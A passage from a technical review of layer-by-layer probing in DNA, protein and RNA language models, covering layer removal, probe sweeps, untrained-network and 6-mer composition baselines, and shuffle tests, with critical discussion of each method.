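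Such a network has far more capacity than a linear probe and can learn motifs by itself. Tang and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network directly on the DNA letters, and it did better than networks trained on the Nucleotide Transformer's states from any layer they tried. The gain from reading all positions therefore doesn't show that the model had already found the motifs. They split the data randomly, and they warn that related sequences on both sides of the split may favour networks that work directly on the letters. For a separate task, predicting where transcription factors bind, they added a composition baseline that uses the frequencies of nucleotide pairs. It roughly matched a network probe on the class token for every factor except CTCF, a protein that helps organise how chromosomes fold.

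### Removing layers

Another way to test a layer's importance is to remove it. Hegde, Nebel and Rahman (2025), in *Reaping the Fruits of LLM Pruning*, removed one layer at a time from DNABERT-2 (12 layers) and from a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer (24 layers). They fine-tuned each shortened model on about 89,000 sequences centred on single-letter variants, half of which probably affect the expression of a gene, and tested it on about 8,800 more.

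Hegde and colleagues called a layer a "cornerstone" if removing it made every performance measure at least 5% worse. Counting from 0, the cornerstones were layers 7 and 11 in DNABERT-2 and layer 0 in the Nucleotide Transformer. They could remove layers 0 to 4, 9 and 10 from DNABERT-2, and layers 3, 11, 13, 15 and 16 from the Nucleotide Transformer, without harming performance. The first layer was dispensable in DNABERT-2 but the most important in the Nucleotide Transformer. They found no pattern of depth common to both models beyond a hint that the final layers matter less, and layer 11, the last layer of DNABERT-2, is an exception to that.

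They then removed several layers together, with these results for AUROC in percent:

| Version | DNABERT-2 | Nucleotide Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Without the harmless layers | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Cornerstone layers only | 67.3 | 67.2 |

A Nucleotide Transformer with only one of its 24 layers keeps more than four fifths of its advantage over chance. This may mean that most of the usable signal is simple. The models received one sequence per variant and did not compare the two versions, so they may have learned which *regions* tend to contain active variants, perhaps from sequence composition. Hegde and colleagues did not include a composition baseline that could test this.

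The small differences in the table mean little. With a test set of this size, an AUROC near 70% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The same test data were also used both to classify the layers and to score the final versions. Three repeat runs of the full Nucleotide Transformer agreed to two decimal places, so they give no useful estimate of the variation between training runs.

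Fine-tuning lets the remaining layers compensate for the missing one. A layer that Hegde and colleagues could remove without harm may still contain the clearest representation of a motif, and a cornerstone layer may matter only because the next layer cannot process its input without it. Their experiment measures which layers a model can be retrained to do without, not where a frozen probe works best.

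### Why these sweeps do not put motifs before regulation

Dalla-Torre and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their multispecies model in two dimensions. Intergenic DNA separated from genes at layer 1, the 5′ UTRs stood out at layer 5, and most of the five kinds of region were distinct by layer 21. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to the sequence one might expect, in which early layers detect motifs and later layers combine them into regulatory relations.

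But these are all types of region, not motifs or relations between distant sites. They also differ in base composition, which could account for the early separation. The plotting method, t-SNE, mainly preserves close neighbours, so two groups can overlap in the plot even if a linear probe would separate them. Probe accuracy in the same model had reached 0.77 by layer 13, close to its maximum.

The 18 benchmark tasks also could not reveal long-range relations. Their inputs are 300 nucleotides long for promoters, 400 for enhancers, 600 for splice sites and 1,000 for histone marks, so an enhancer thousands of nucleotides from its promoter never appears in the same input as that promoter. Each label also describes one window instead of a pair of positions. A peak in a late layer on the enhancer task would therefore not show how the model connects an enhancer to its promoter.

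The best layer is also a poor measure of where a property emerges, because a curve can be nearly flat for many layers before it peaks. The first layer to reach some share of the maximum is a better measure. In the region-type curves, the 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on human genomes reaches 95% of its maximum at layer 9, while its multispecies counterpart, which has the same architecture but different training data, does so at layer 13. Both reach 90% by layer 9. To support the claim that motifs come before regulation, a study would need to find a difference in depth larger than these shifts, on tasks of similar difficulty, since a harder task may need more layers even when all the relevant letters are close together.

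None of these studies reports a control task or a probe on an untrained copy of the model. The rise over the first 13 layers of the Nucleotide Transformer could therefore come partly from mixing of neighbouring tokens that would also occur with random weights, as in Alain and Bengio's network for handwritten digits. This doubt applies less to the weakness of many final layers, because the late layers being compared all come after many rounds of mixing. The cause of that weakness is still unknown. The last layers may lose other information as they become more specialised for predicting letters, an explanation that has more support in protein models.

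## Layer-by-layer probing of protein and RNA models

The DNA sweeps don't settle whether local patterns appear in earlier layers than distant relations, or why final layers are often weak. Proteins are better suited to testing both. A protein's chain of amino acids, or residues, folds into a shape that brings distant parts of the chain together. Experiments have determined that shape for many proteins, so a researcher can look up which distant residues touch. *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (2019), an early benchmark, includes a protein in which residue 8 touches residue 136. A protein of known shape with 300 residues provides a distance for each of its 44,850 residue pairs, but no comparable list exists for enhancers and promoters.

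### The early finding: simple properties first

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) fitted linear probes to each layer of a 12-layer masked protein model. They trained the probes to predict secondary structure (whether a residue is part of a helix, a strand or a turn), binding sites (where the protein attaches to other molecules) and contacts between residues. They counted two residues as a contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in space and at least six positions apart in the chain. For contacts, the probe received the elementwise differences and products of the two residues' hidden states. The products let a linear probe detect a match between two residues, as a bilinear probe does.

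Probes could detect secondary structure in the lower layers, but binding sites and contacts only in deeper ones. Contact information built up gradually in the hidden states, but probes on the attention weights detected it mainly in the last one or two layers. In one last-layer attention head (one of the parallel copies of the attention step), 44.7% of the strong attention weights linked residues in contact, although only 1.3% of all residue pairs are in contact.

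One might expect this order in DNA, with local patterns first and distant relations later. The evidence for this order is limited. Vig and colleagues scored the three tasks with different measures, which makes the depths hard to compare, and they had no untrained baseline for the probes. For the attention analysis, they tried networks with random weights, but these never produced attention strong enough to be counted, so they shuffled the trained model's attention weights instead.

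### Thirteen models and fifteen tasks

Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger sweep in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* and did not find a fixed progression from simple to complex properties. They probed every layer of nine bidirectional and four autoregressive models, which had between 6 and 36 layers. Twelve of the 15 tasks label a whole protein, for example with its melting temperature or its location in the cell, and for these they averaged the hidden states over all residues. The other three tasks label each residue: two versions of secondary structure, and binding to small molecules. They fitted a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts from the ten training examples with the most similar vectors. Three models lack residue-level results, which leaves 186 combinations of model and task.

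The last layer was the best in 21% of these cases with linear probes and in 16% with nearest-neighbour probes, compared with about 5% expected for a layer picked at random. The median loss from using the last layer instead of the best one was about 0.03 on whole-protein tasks (in MCC or correlation, depending on the task) and about 0.005 on residue-level tasks. Performance on residue-level tasks rose through almost all layers, while on most whole-protein tasks it peaked earlier and then declined.

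The table gives the linear probe's score at the best layer and at the last layer for three of the models. ProGen2 is autoregressive.

| Task | ESM-2 650M | ESMC 600M | ProGen2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent or not | 0.815 → 0.435 | 0.837 → 0.310 | 0.739 → 0.517 |
| Type of fold | 0.851 → 0.778 | 0.843 → 0.217 | 0.761 → 0.719 |
| Membrane protein or not | 0.714 → 0.705 | 0.722 → 0.625 | 0.676 → 0.667 |
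| Melting temperature | 0.761 → 0.761 | 0.792 → 0.784 | 0.724 → 0.724 |
| Secondary structure (per residue) | 0.780 → 0.776 | 0.791 → 0.787 | 0.588 → 0.567 |
| Binding (per residue) | 0.332 → 0.320 | 0.350 → 0.336 | 0.242 → 0.217 |

All these scores come from validation splits, and the best layer was selected using the same scores, which inflates its lead. This inflation cannot explain a drop from 0.815 to 0.435, but it could account for many of the differences near the median.

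Some low scores at the last layer also result from the probe. On one data set of protein stability, the linear probe on the last layer of ESMC 300M had a correlation of −0.55 with the measured values. The nearest-neighbour probe on the same states reached 0.73, so the information was still available and the linear fit must have failed. The evidence that the same model loses fold information is more convincing, because the scores of both probes fell, from 0.846 to 0.217 for the linear probe and from 0.817 to 0.344 for the nearest-neighbour probe.

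The last layer did best on data from the Meltome Atlas, a collection of melting temperatures for proteins from 13 species. The two tasks based on it, predicting melting temperature and predicting species, account for 15 of the 31 whole-protein cases where the last layer performed best. Joeres and colleagues note that melting temperature depends strongly on species, which correlates with amino acid composition. Composition is easy to read near the input and again near the output, where the model has to predict the amino acid. A late peak on such a task is therefore not evidence that the property is complex.

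Early peaks can be equally misleading. Early layers gave the best results on the fluorescence data, which consist of some 54,000 mutants of a single protein, on average 97% identical in sequence. To predict a mutation's effect among such similar sequences, a probe may need little more than a record of which letters changed. In a further analysis of designed proteins, probes did better when their training data contained enough similar sequences, and this mattered more than whether the model's own training data included similar proteins.

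Changing the difficulty of a task on the same data made little difference to the shape of the curve. The correlation was 0.996 between the curves for three-class and eight-class secondary structure, and 0.978 between those for recognising membrane proteins and choosing among ten locations in the cell. It was lower, at 0.68, between the curves for classifying fluorescence and predicting its strength. The results suggest that the data can matter more than how finely the labels divide them, although correlation ignores differences in level and the labels in each pair are closely related.

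### Does the training objective explain the late layers?

Joeres and colleagues propose that layers become steadily better at the objective the model was trained on, and that the late layers help with other tasks only as far as those tasks resemble it. They tested this in three experiments:

1. They probed the original models for the training objective itself, using 10,000 protein sequences. For the ESM-2 models, they hid 15% of the residues and predicted each hidden amino acid from the state at its position. For ProGen2, they cut each sequence at a random point and predicted the next token. The error fell almost continuously with depth.
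2. They fine-tuned ESM-2 150M separately on six tasks and probed its layers again. Performance on each of these tasks now generally rose all the way to the last layer.
3. They probed the fine-tuned models for hidden amino acids, and the error was higher than in the original model.

The experiments show that training can determine which information is easiest to read at the end of a network. They are weaker evidence that mismatched objectives caused the original decline, because fine-tuning attaches the new objective to the last layer, where improvement would be expected whatever caused the earlier weakness. The fine-tuning experiments also cover only one model and use validation data both to select the fine-tuned version and to score the probes. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026), which applied nearest-neighbour probes to fine-tuned models, suggests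 that fine-tuning amplifies a structure across layers that was already partly present.

Two models in the sweep, ProtT5 and ProstT5, allow a more direct comparison. ProstT5 is a version of ProtT5 trained further to translate between amino acids and an alphabet describing local three-dimensional structure. At the last layer, ProstT5 scored higher than ProtT5 on secondary structure (0.821 versus 0.783) and fold type (0.748 versus 0.704), but lower on melting temperature (0.532 versus 0.835) and species (0.707 versus 0.849). The architecture and starting weights were the same, so the additional training must be responsible for these differences, although it changed the data as well as the objective.

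An older experiment, *Profile Prediction* (2020), trained models from the start to predict a profile, which summarises the amino acids that related proteins have at each position. These models were better than models with masked training at recognising distantly related proteins and predicting fluorescence, but worse at predicting stability. The experiment compared whole models rather than layers, but it supports the idea that the training objective affects which properties are easy to extract.

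A mismatch still does not predict which layer will work best for a given task. Melting temperature is a property of the whole protein, yet many models predict it best from the last layer. Binding is a residue-level property, but in ProstT5 the score dropped from 0.417 at the best layer to 0.357 at the last. Joeres and colleagues say they cannot explain why whole-protein tasks peak at different layers. Their comparison also confounds the objective with pooling, because they averaged hidden states for every whole-protein task but no residue-level task. Averaging hidden states over short windows before probing for residue-level labels would help separate the two.

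### What the late layers contribute

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, measured the contribution of each layer without fitting probes to biological labels. They studied 26 models from seven families. In the masked models, they hid 15% of the residues, skipped one layer at a random subset of positions, and measured how much this changed later layers at hidden positions where the layer had not been skipped. The effect was usually large for early and middle layers and small for late ones. This difference grew with model size in most families. In the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, skipping a single layer had little effect across much of the second half of the model.

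Part of this pattern follows from the method. A change at one position can reach another only through attention in a later layer, so skipping the last layer cannot have any effect by this measure. A late layer that makes important changes within each position would also appear inactive.

Their other measurements avoid that problem. They predicted the masked amino acid from the states after each layer, using a small output step tuned for that layer. The most likely amino acid often stopped changing well before the last layer, while the probabilities kept moving toward their final values. They also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations in 217 laboratory data sets, with the model's standard output step and no further training. In ESM-2 models with at least 650 million parameters, these predictions were strong by the middle layers and improved only slightly after that.

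Supervised probes often perform worse on the late layers, but these mutation scores do not, even though both can be used on the same kind of data. This is because a mutation score uses the predicted probabilities of amino acids, which the late layers refine, while a supervised probe can use any information in the states, including local sequence context that is clearer in the early layers. The best layer for predicting mutation effects therefore depends on which method the researcher uses.

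ESM3, which accepts protein structures as well as sequences, is an exception. Its mutation scores barely changed over the first 60% of its layers, then improved. In those early layers, the representations of a protein's sequence and of its structure were very similar, so Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. Layers at the same relative depth can have different functions in different models.

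### Two RNA models with opposite profiles

RNA also folds, mainly by pairing bases within the same strand. When a mutation breaks a pair, a second mutation that restores it is more likely to survive, so paired positions tend to change together over evolution. A model can learn this co-evolution from sequences alone.

Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, looked for co-evolution without training a probe. Their method, REDIAL, changes each letter of the RNA in turn and measures how far the hidden states at all positions move. If $\tilde h_j^{(\ell)}$ is the normalised state at position $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $x_{i \to a}$ is the sequence with letter $a$ at position $i$, the coupling between the two positions is

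$$C_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_a \left\lVert \tilde h_j^{(\ell)}(x_{i \to a}) - \tilde h_j^{(\ell)}(x) \right\rVert^2}.$$

They corrected for positions that respond strongly to everything, then compared the couplings with the contacts in 533 solved RNA structures. No part of the method is trained on those structures, so it needs no control for probe capacity.

They applied it to each layer of RNA-FM and StructRFM, two masked models with 12 layers. In RNA-FM, most of the co-evolution signal appeared in the first six layers. In StructRFM, most of it appeared in the last two layers, and very little in the first ten. A separate test measured how well the models could still recover the sequence when some layers were bypassed. Bypassing the first six layers of StructRFM or the last three of RNA-FM reduced recovery only slightly.

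The best layers for the two tests also differed within a single model, StructRFM. Layers 8, 9 and 12 contributed most to finding contacts, but only the last two layers improved sequence recovery. Results varied widely between molecules, which the averages don't show. StructRFM had no useful signal for a simple hairpin until after layer 11, but parts of the structure of two transfer RNAs were visible from layer 2.

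StructRFM's training often hid both members of a predicted base pair at once, so neither could be used to predict the other. That may have delayed the signal to later layers, but RNA-FM also has a different vocabulary and width, and two models are too few to identify the cause. The comparison does show that models of the same depth, trained on the same kind of molecule, can represent distant pairs at opposite ends of the network.

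Teng and colleagues also found a case in which a trained predictor probably supplied an answer that the language model lacked. REDIAL detected no co-evolution in RNA-FM for an RNA from HIV, yet RhoFold+, a structure predictor built on RNA-FM, predicted its structure correctly. Many solved structures of this RNA are publicly available, so RhoFold+ had probably memorised the fold. For another RNA with no solved structure, RhoFold+ predicted an unfolded chain, although laboratory evidence indicates that this RNA folds. A large probe could also succeed by memorising.

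### Distances in a model trained to predict structure

If the training objective shapes the late layers, a model trained to predict structure should represent distances best in its last layers. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) probed OpenFold, an open version of the structure predictor AlphaFold2. Its main part, the Evoformer, has 48 layers and stores a vector $z_{ij}$ of 128 numbers for every ordered pair of residues. They fitted probes to $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$ at each layer to predict how far apart the two residues are in OpenFold's final structure. They tested the probes on held-out proteins, except for a variant fitted within single proteins.

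For a linear probe shared by all pairs, the $R^2$ rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.83 at layer 18, stayed almost level until layer 33, and then rose to 0.93 at the last layer. In *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), linear probes likewise reached about 0.9 in the late layers of OpenFold and two other structure predictors. Information about electric charge entered the pair vectors much earlier. This order resembles the one Vig and colleagues described, but these predictors were trained on the distances that appear late.

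A probe could reach a high $R^2$ for distance partly by using the separation $|i-j|$ alone, because residues close together in the chain must also be close in space. If that separation became easier to read with depth, $R^2$ would rise too, even if the model learned nothing about the fold. Khire and colleagues therefore also fitted separate linear probes for six ranges of separation (1, 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–49, and 50 or more residues). Each probe has its own weights and constant, so the approximate separation is available at every layer. This has the same purpose as conditional probing, with separation as the baseline.

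The errors of these probes still decreased in two phases, up to about layer 20 and again from about layer 30, so easier access to the approximate separation cannot explain the improvement. Separation still affects the overall score, because the six sets of predictions are combined before scoring and the differences between the ranges count as explained variation. Only the error within each range shows what the model adds, and in the widest range even that error may depend partly on the exact separation.

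The probe's target is OpenFold's own prediction, so the curve shows only how early the model's final answer becomes readable, and only for proteins that the model predicts well. The study also had no untrained network for comparison.

### What carries over to DNA

A DNA study should report how much probe performance drops at the last layer and confirm large drops with a second kind of probe. It should not assume that a depth found in one model applies to another, because the two RNA models differed. REDIAL may also suit DNA better than the protein method it adapts, which measures changes in the output probabilities. That method was noisy for RNA, which Teng and colleagues attribute to the small alphabet, and DNA also has four letters.

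The explanation based on the training objective applies less well to regulatory DNA. As Nagai and colleagues argue, training to predict letters mostly rewards learning the background there, because each position is less constrained than in a protein. The late layers of a DNA model could therefore become very good at predicting letters while enhancers become harder to detect, even with a probe at the exact position. Splice sites are closer to the protein case because their letters are strongly constrained. If the objective matters in the same way, a probe at a splice site should keep improving until near the last layers of a masked model, and a mean-pooled probe should peak earlier.

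Getting ground-truth labels is the larger obstacle. A solved protein structure provides a label for every pair of residues, and a protein usually has one main shape. But an enhancer may act on a promoter in one cell type and not in another, and experiments have tested only a small share of the possible pairs. Separate probes for each range of distance would be useful here too, but they need many examples. If 3,000 tested pairs were spread evenly over six ranges, each probe would have 500 examples. A linear probe that takes two hidden states of width 1,024 as input has 2,048 weights, so it could typically fit any labels for 500 pairs.

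A researcher could get more labels by copying the Evoformer design and using the model's own output as the target. With AlphaGenome's contact maps, they could measure at which layer the final map becomes readable, for as many pairs as needed. This would locate the model's prediction of physical contact, but that prediction may be wrong, and physical contact is not the same as regulation.

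## Comparisons with sequence composition and untrained networks

The rise in probe accuracy over the first 13 layers of the Nucleotide Transformer may come from training, from differences in base composition, or from the way any network with that architecture, even an untrained one, mixes information across the sequence. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using selectivity, so they fit classifiers to sequence composition and to the outputs of untrained networks, and compare the scores with those from the trained model.

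| Replacement | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| k-mer frequencies | runs of up to k letters | where the runs lie and how they are arranged |
| One-hot sequence, with a supervised network trained from scratch | every letter in its place | everything learned from unlabelled DNA |
| The same model with random weights | tokens, width, depth and mixing | all learning except the probe's |

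One-hot encoding represents each letter of a sequence as one 1 and three 0s. It keeps the whole sequence, but a network that receives it has to learn every motif from the labels.

If a model outperforms k-mer frequencies but not an untrained copy of itself, its advantage probably comes from the architecture. If it outperforms both but not a supervised network trained on one-hot sequence, its training has produced useful features, but a network can learn better ones from the labels alone.

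### Untrained networks for language

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained two-layer recurrent networks on several objectives and compared them with an untrained network of the same design with random weights. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either the part of speech or one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives percent accuracy for the better of the two recurrent layers in the untrained network and in the language model trained on the most data. "Lookup" gives each word its most frequent tag.

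| Task and share of labels | Untrained | Language model | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 93.7 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags, 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, from about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network scores only 3 points below the language model on parts of speech and 8 points below it on supertags. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network falls below the lookup, while the language model loses 2 points on parts of speech.

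Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many labels can identify neighbouring words from an untrained network's hidden states and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from the hidden state. Probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. Retaining more information about neighbouring words therefore can't explain why trained networks predict tags better.

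DNA has only four letters, so memorising neighbours should take far fewer examples than in English. The three letters on either side of a GT can form only 4,096 combinations, and the donor example has 14,000 training windows, so an untrained baseline could be very strong. Running it with both 140 and 14,000 windows would be much more informative than using either size alone.

The results by layer matter even more for the question of depth. In the untrained network, the first layer predicted parts of speech better than the second (93.7% against 90.5%), as it did in most of the trained ones. The first layer was also better for identifying a word's immediate neighbours, and the second for more distant words. The same pattern held in untrained networks with up to four layers. Researchers might hope to find this order in a DNA model, with local information in early layers and distant information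 in later ones, but these networks show it without training. In convolutional DNA models, too, each layer draws on a wider stretch of sequence than the one before, so researchers need to probe the same layers of an untrained version before concluding that a model learned this order.

An untrained transformer mixes its input differently. If the initial weights are small, every query matches every key about equally well, and for $n$ tokens the attention weights are all close to $1/n$. The first layer then adds almost the same vector at every position:

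$$\sum_j a_{ij} V h_j \approx V \bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of the input vectors. As with mean pooling at layer 0, that mean depends only on how often each token occurs. A probe can read the token at its own position and the composition of the window, but hardly anything about the order of the neighbours. An untrained transformer is thus close to a composition baseline, whereas an untrained convolutional network passes on the neighbouring letters themselves. The gain over random weights will tend to look larger for a transformer, even if both models have learned equally much.

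### Untrained DNA models

*Tokenization to Transfer*, a 2026 conference paper first circulated as *Genomic Foundationless Models*, compares seven DNA models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks and finds that the copies perform surprisingly well. The individual figures below come from Papernotes' unofficial summary of the paper.

Most of the comparisons involve fine-tuning both versions. By the time of the test the "random" model has learned a great deal from the labels, so the experiment has more in common with the one-hot baseline than with a probe on frozen weights. On tasks about histone marks, pretraining raised the MCC by these amounts:

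| Model | Unit of input | Gain in MCC from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Caduceus | single nucleotides | 0.014 |
| HyenaDNA | single nucleotides | 0.031 |
| DNABERT-2 | learned subwords | 0.059 |
| Nucleotide Transformer (500M) | 6-mers | 0.111 |
| GENA-LM | learned subwords | 0.121 |
| Mistral-DNA | single nucleotides | 0.148 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 (50M) | 6-mers | 0.177 |

Caduceus gained little from pretraining because its randomly initialized copy already reached about 0.62. The paper attributes much of the variation between models to tokenization. A network that reads single nucleotides has only four input vectors, while one that reads 6-mers has 4,096. Before training, those 4,096 vectors don't reflect that CAGGTA and CAGGTG differ by one letter, so there is more for the network to learn in pretraining. Mistral-DNA does not fit this pattern, and the seven models also differ in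 size and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tokenization.

One experiment does use frozen weights, max-pooling the hidden states and fitting boosted decision trees to sort sequences into nine types. With 64 numbers per state, the pretrained models did better, but when the random models were wider, five of the seven overtook their pretrained counterparts. Random features can work well here because each coordinate responds most strongly to some arbitrary short pattern, and its maximum over the sequence records whether anything similar occurs, so more coordinates cover more patterns. Since width alone also increases what a classifier can fit, comparisons should use models of equal width, and this result is only weak evidence that pretraining taught the models nothing.

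Papernotes also reports that in some models, mutating half of the letters left the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings above 0.99. This is weak evidence that the embeddings are insensitive to mutation, because cosine similarity is dominated by whatever all embeddings have in common. If every sequence shares a large constant vector, two embeddings can point in almost the same direction and still differ in ways that a linear probe detects easily. The paper's other measurement, which uses the models' own probabilities, avoids this problem. Those probabilities separated harmful from harmless mutations with an AUROC between 0.345 and 0.536, which is no better than chance.

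*Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* compares frozen trained and untrained models more directly, though its models are of gene activity rather than sequence. Its probes predict which of four age groups a blood donor belongs to, so chance is 0.25. Balanced accuracy for Geneformer was 0.344 with the published weights and 0.236 with random ones. For layer 9 of scGPT, it was 0.276 with the published weights and 0.278 with random ones. The paper concludes that scGPT's age signal comes from its architecture and input. But an untrained baseline is informative only when the trained model clearly beats chance, and both scGPT values are within one standard deviation (more than 0.03) of chance. It is therefore doubtful that there was an age signal to explain.

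### Five DNA models against 6-mer counts

Civale and colleagues compared model states with sequence composition on a much larger scale. They fitted random forests, classifiers that combine the predictions of several hundred decision trees, to mean-pooled states from the final layer of five models. Their 57 data sets cover promoters, enhancers, splice sites, protein binding, histone marks, DNA methylation and other tasks. The baseline was the same kind of forest fitted to the frequencies of all 4,096 6-mers.

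| Model | Data sets where 6-mers win | Mean change in MCC when added to 6-mers | Data sets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 (650M) | 13 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo 2 (1B) | 52 | −0.075 | 8 |

Counting 6-mers usually works better than probing three of the five models, and it takes almost no compute. The use of a forest as the probe doesn't explain this result. With linear and network probes, NTv3 still did much better than 6-mers, Caduceus did about as well and the other three did worse. NTv3's average lead over 6-mers was largest with the linear probe (0.096, compared with 0.061 with the forest).

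The baseline could have been stronger, too. With only the 256 4-mer frequencies, it beat HyenaDNA on 48 data sets instead of 40, and in hindsight 4-mers were the best choice for 28 of the 57. Either coarse composition is informative for many of these tasks, or the forest overfits less with fewer features. Treating each k-mer and its reverse complement as one feature helped on 20 of the 26 data sets in which the strand should not matter.

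NTv3 beat k-mer counts on every splice-site data set, even with the best k for each, and on 83% of the promoter sets. It did not beat them on any of the virus sets or any set from one collection of methylation sites. The splice-site result is less impressive than it looks, because the counts show whether GTAAGT occurs somewhere in the window but not whether it is at the centre, where the candidate site is. A classifier given only the central letters would also beat them.

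Evo 2 may have come last as much because of the layer tested as because of the model itself. Civale and colleagues used only final layers, and Robson and Ioannidis found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 does badly in its late layers. Nobody has shown that the smaller version tested here declines in the same way, but the comparison should be repeated on its intermediate layers before anyone concludes that it encodes less information than a table of counts. Changing the readout to max pooling also raised its mean MCC from 0.245 to 0.295, though that was still well below the baseline.

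### Adding a model to the counts

A model can lose to 6-mers and still contain something they lack. Civale and colleagues therefore also joined each model's states to the 6-mer frequencies and retrained the forest, which is close to conditional probing with composition as the baseline. They measured

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \text{MCC}([K, X]) - \text{MCC}(K),$$

where $K$ contains the 6-mer frequencies and $X$ the model's states. The last two columns of the table give the results. A second analysis with different forest settings and rescaled features gave nearly the same averages, including +0.071 for NTv3 and −0.076 for Evo 2.

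Evo 2's value is negative (−0.075) even though the forest still has every 6-mer frequency, probably because of how forests choose features. At each branching point, a tree considers a random subset of the features, about as many as the square root of the total. Evo 2 adds 1,920 features to the 4,096 6-mer frequencies, so nearly a third of the 78 or so candidates at each branch come from Evo 2, leaving fewer useful 6-mers to choose from. Continuous values also offer many more places to split than sparse counts, which makes them more likely to fit noise. Evo 2's states may therefore contain new information, but not enough to offset the harm from adding so many features. Joining the 6-mers to states from an untrained copy of each model would measure that harm directly and make NTv3's gain easier to interpret.

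### How much of an embedding is composition?

Another of their analyses predicts the embedding itself. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, estimates each coordinate of a model's pooled state from the 6-mer frequencies. This divides the embedding into a predicted part and a residual:

$$\hat X = f_{\text{ridge}}(K), \qquad E = X - \hat X.$$

The fit was closest for HyenaDNA and Caduceus, whose $R^2$ on held-out sequences, averaged over coordinates, had medians of 0.75 and 0.71. The median was 0.51 for NTv3, 0.19 for DNABERT-2 and 0.17 for Evo 2.

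These numbers do not reliably measure how much of a model is "only composition" or how sophisticated it is. Evo 2 has the lowest value and the worst results, while Caduceus has the second highest value and improves on 6-mers. The residual can contain noise and also composition in a form that a linear map misses, such as a coordinate that switches on when GC content passes 60%. For HyenaDNA, DNABERT-2 and Evo 2, classifiers did about as well with the predicted part as with the whole embedding, or better. Even for NTv3, the residual alone was no better than 6-mer counts at the median. Civale and colleagues therefore treat the division as a description of the embeddings and rely on the joining experiment for claims about usefulness.

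### Shuffles that keep every 6-mer

The most direct test of order rearranges a sequence without changing its composition. To preserve 6-mer counts, the method treats each run of five letters as a point and each occurrence of a 6-mer as an arrow from its first five letters to its last five. A DNA sequence is then a path that follows each arrow once, and any other path that does so spells a sequence with the same 6-mer counts.

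A shuffle that preserves 6-mers swaps the stretches that lie between repeated runs of five letters. Similarly, a shuffle that preserves 3-mers can turn ACGACTAC into ACTACGAC by swapping the G and the T that lie between the repeated ACs. Both sequences contain the same six 3-mers (ACG, CGA, GAC, ACT, CTA and TAC).

Civale and colleagues shuffled every sequence three times and ran NTv3, HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 with linear probes on the shuffled sequences. The table gives the average fall in MCC.

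| Probe | NTv3 | HyenaDNA | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original sequences | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.024 |
| Refitted to the shuffled ones | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The lower row is the fairer measure because the probe is refitted. A shuffled sequence may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and its hidden states may shift in ways that make an existing probe less accurate even when no relevant information is lost. With refitting, NTv3 still lost performance on 53 of the 57 data sets, and it tended to lose more where its lead over 6-mers was larger. HyenaDNA is also sensitive to order, but adding it to the 6-mer counts did not improve performance on average.

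The order that the shuffle destroys need not be long-range. Many motifs are longer than six letters, and the shuffle can cut through them. It also moves a splice site away from the centre of its window. Because the shuffle removes more than distant relations, the fall of 0.079 does not establish a minimum for how much of them NTv3 represents.

The test has little power on short sequences. In random sequences, a 400-letter window contains about 76 pairs of matching five-letter runs, which allow many rearrangements. A 50-letter window contains about one pair, and a single pair allows none. Civale and colleagues left unchanged any sequences that could not be shuffled, which pulls the average fall towards zero.

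This design would suit a layer sweep well, although the study used it only on the final layer. At each layer, a researcher could compare probes on the original sequences with probes refitted to the shuffled ones, and find the depth at which their performance diverges. Repeating the sweep with shuffles that preserve 2-mers, 6-mers and 10-mers would show whether longer arrangements start to matter at greater depth.

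### One-hot sequence and supervised networks

Sequence composition is a weak baseline if better methods exist. Tang and colleagues found that convolutional networks did better on one-hot sequence than on any layer they tried of the Nucleotide Transformer. One-hot input also beat the states of DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA at predicting how strongly short sequences drive expression. The exception was GPN, a convolutional language model that they had trained themselves on the human genome. A larger supervised network, trained from scratch on one-hot sequence, did best.

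Tang and colleagues then predicted where each of ten transcription factors binds in one human cell line. One-hot input was again modestly better than embeddings from DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and the Nucleotide Transformer, while GPN embeddings were occasionally better than one-hot input. They infer that the embeddings probably do not contain explicit information about binding motifs. They suggest that the embeddings instead preserve the DNA sequence well enough for a convolutional network to find the motifs itself, much as it does from one-hot input.

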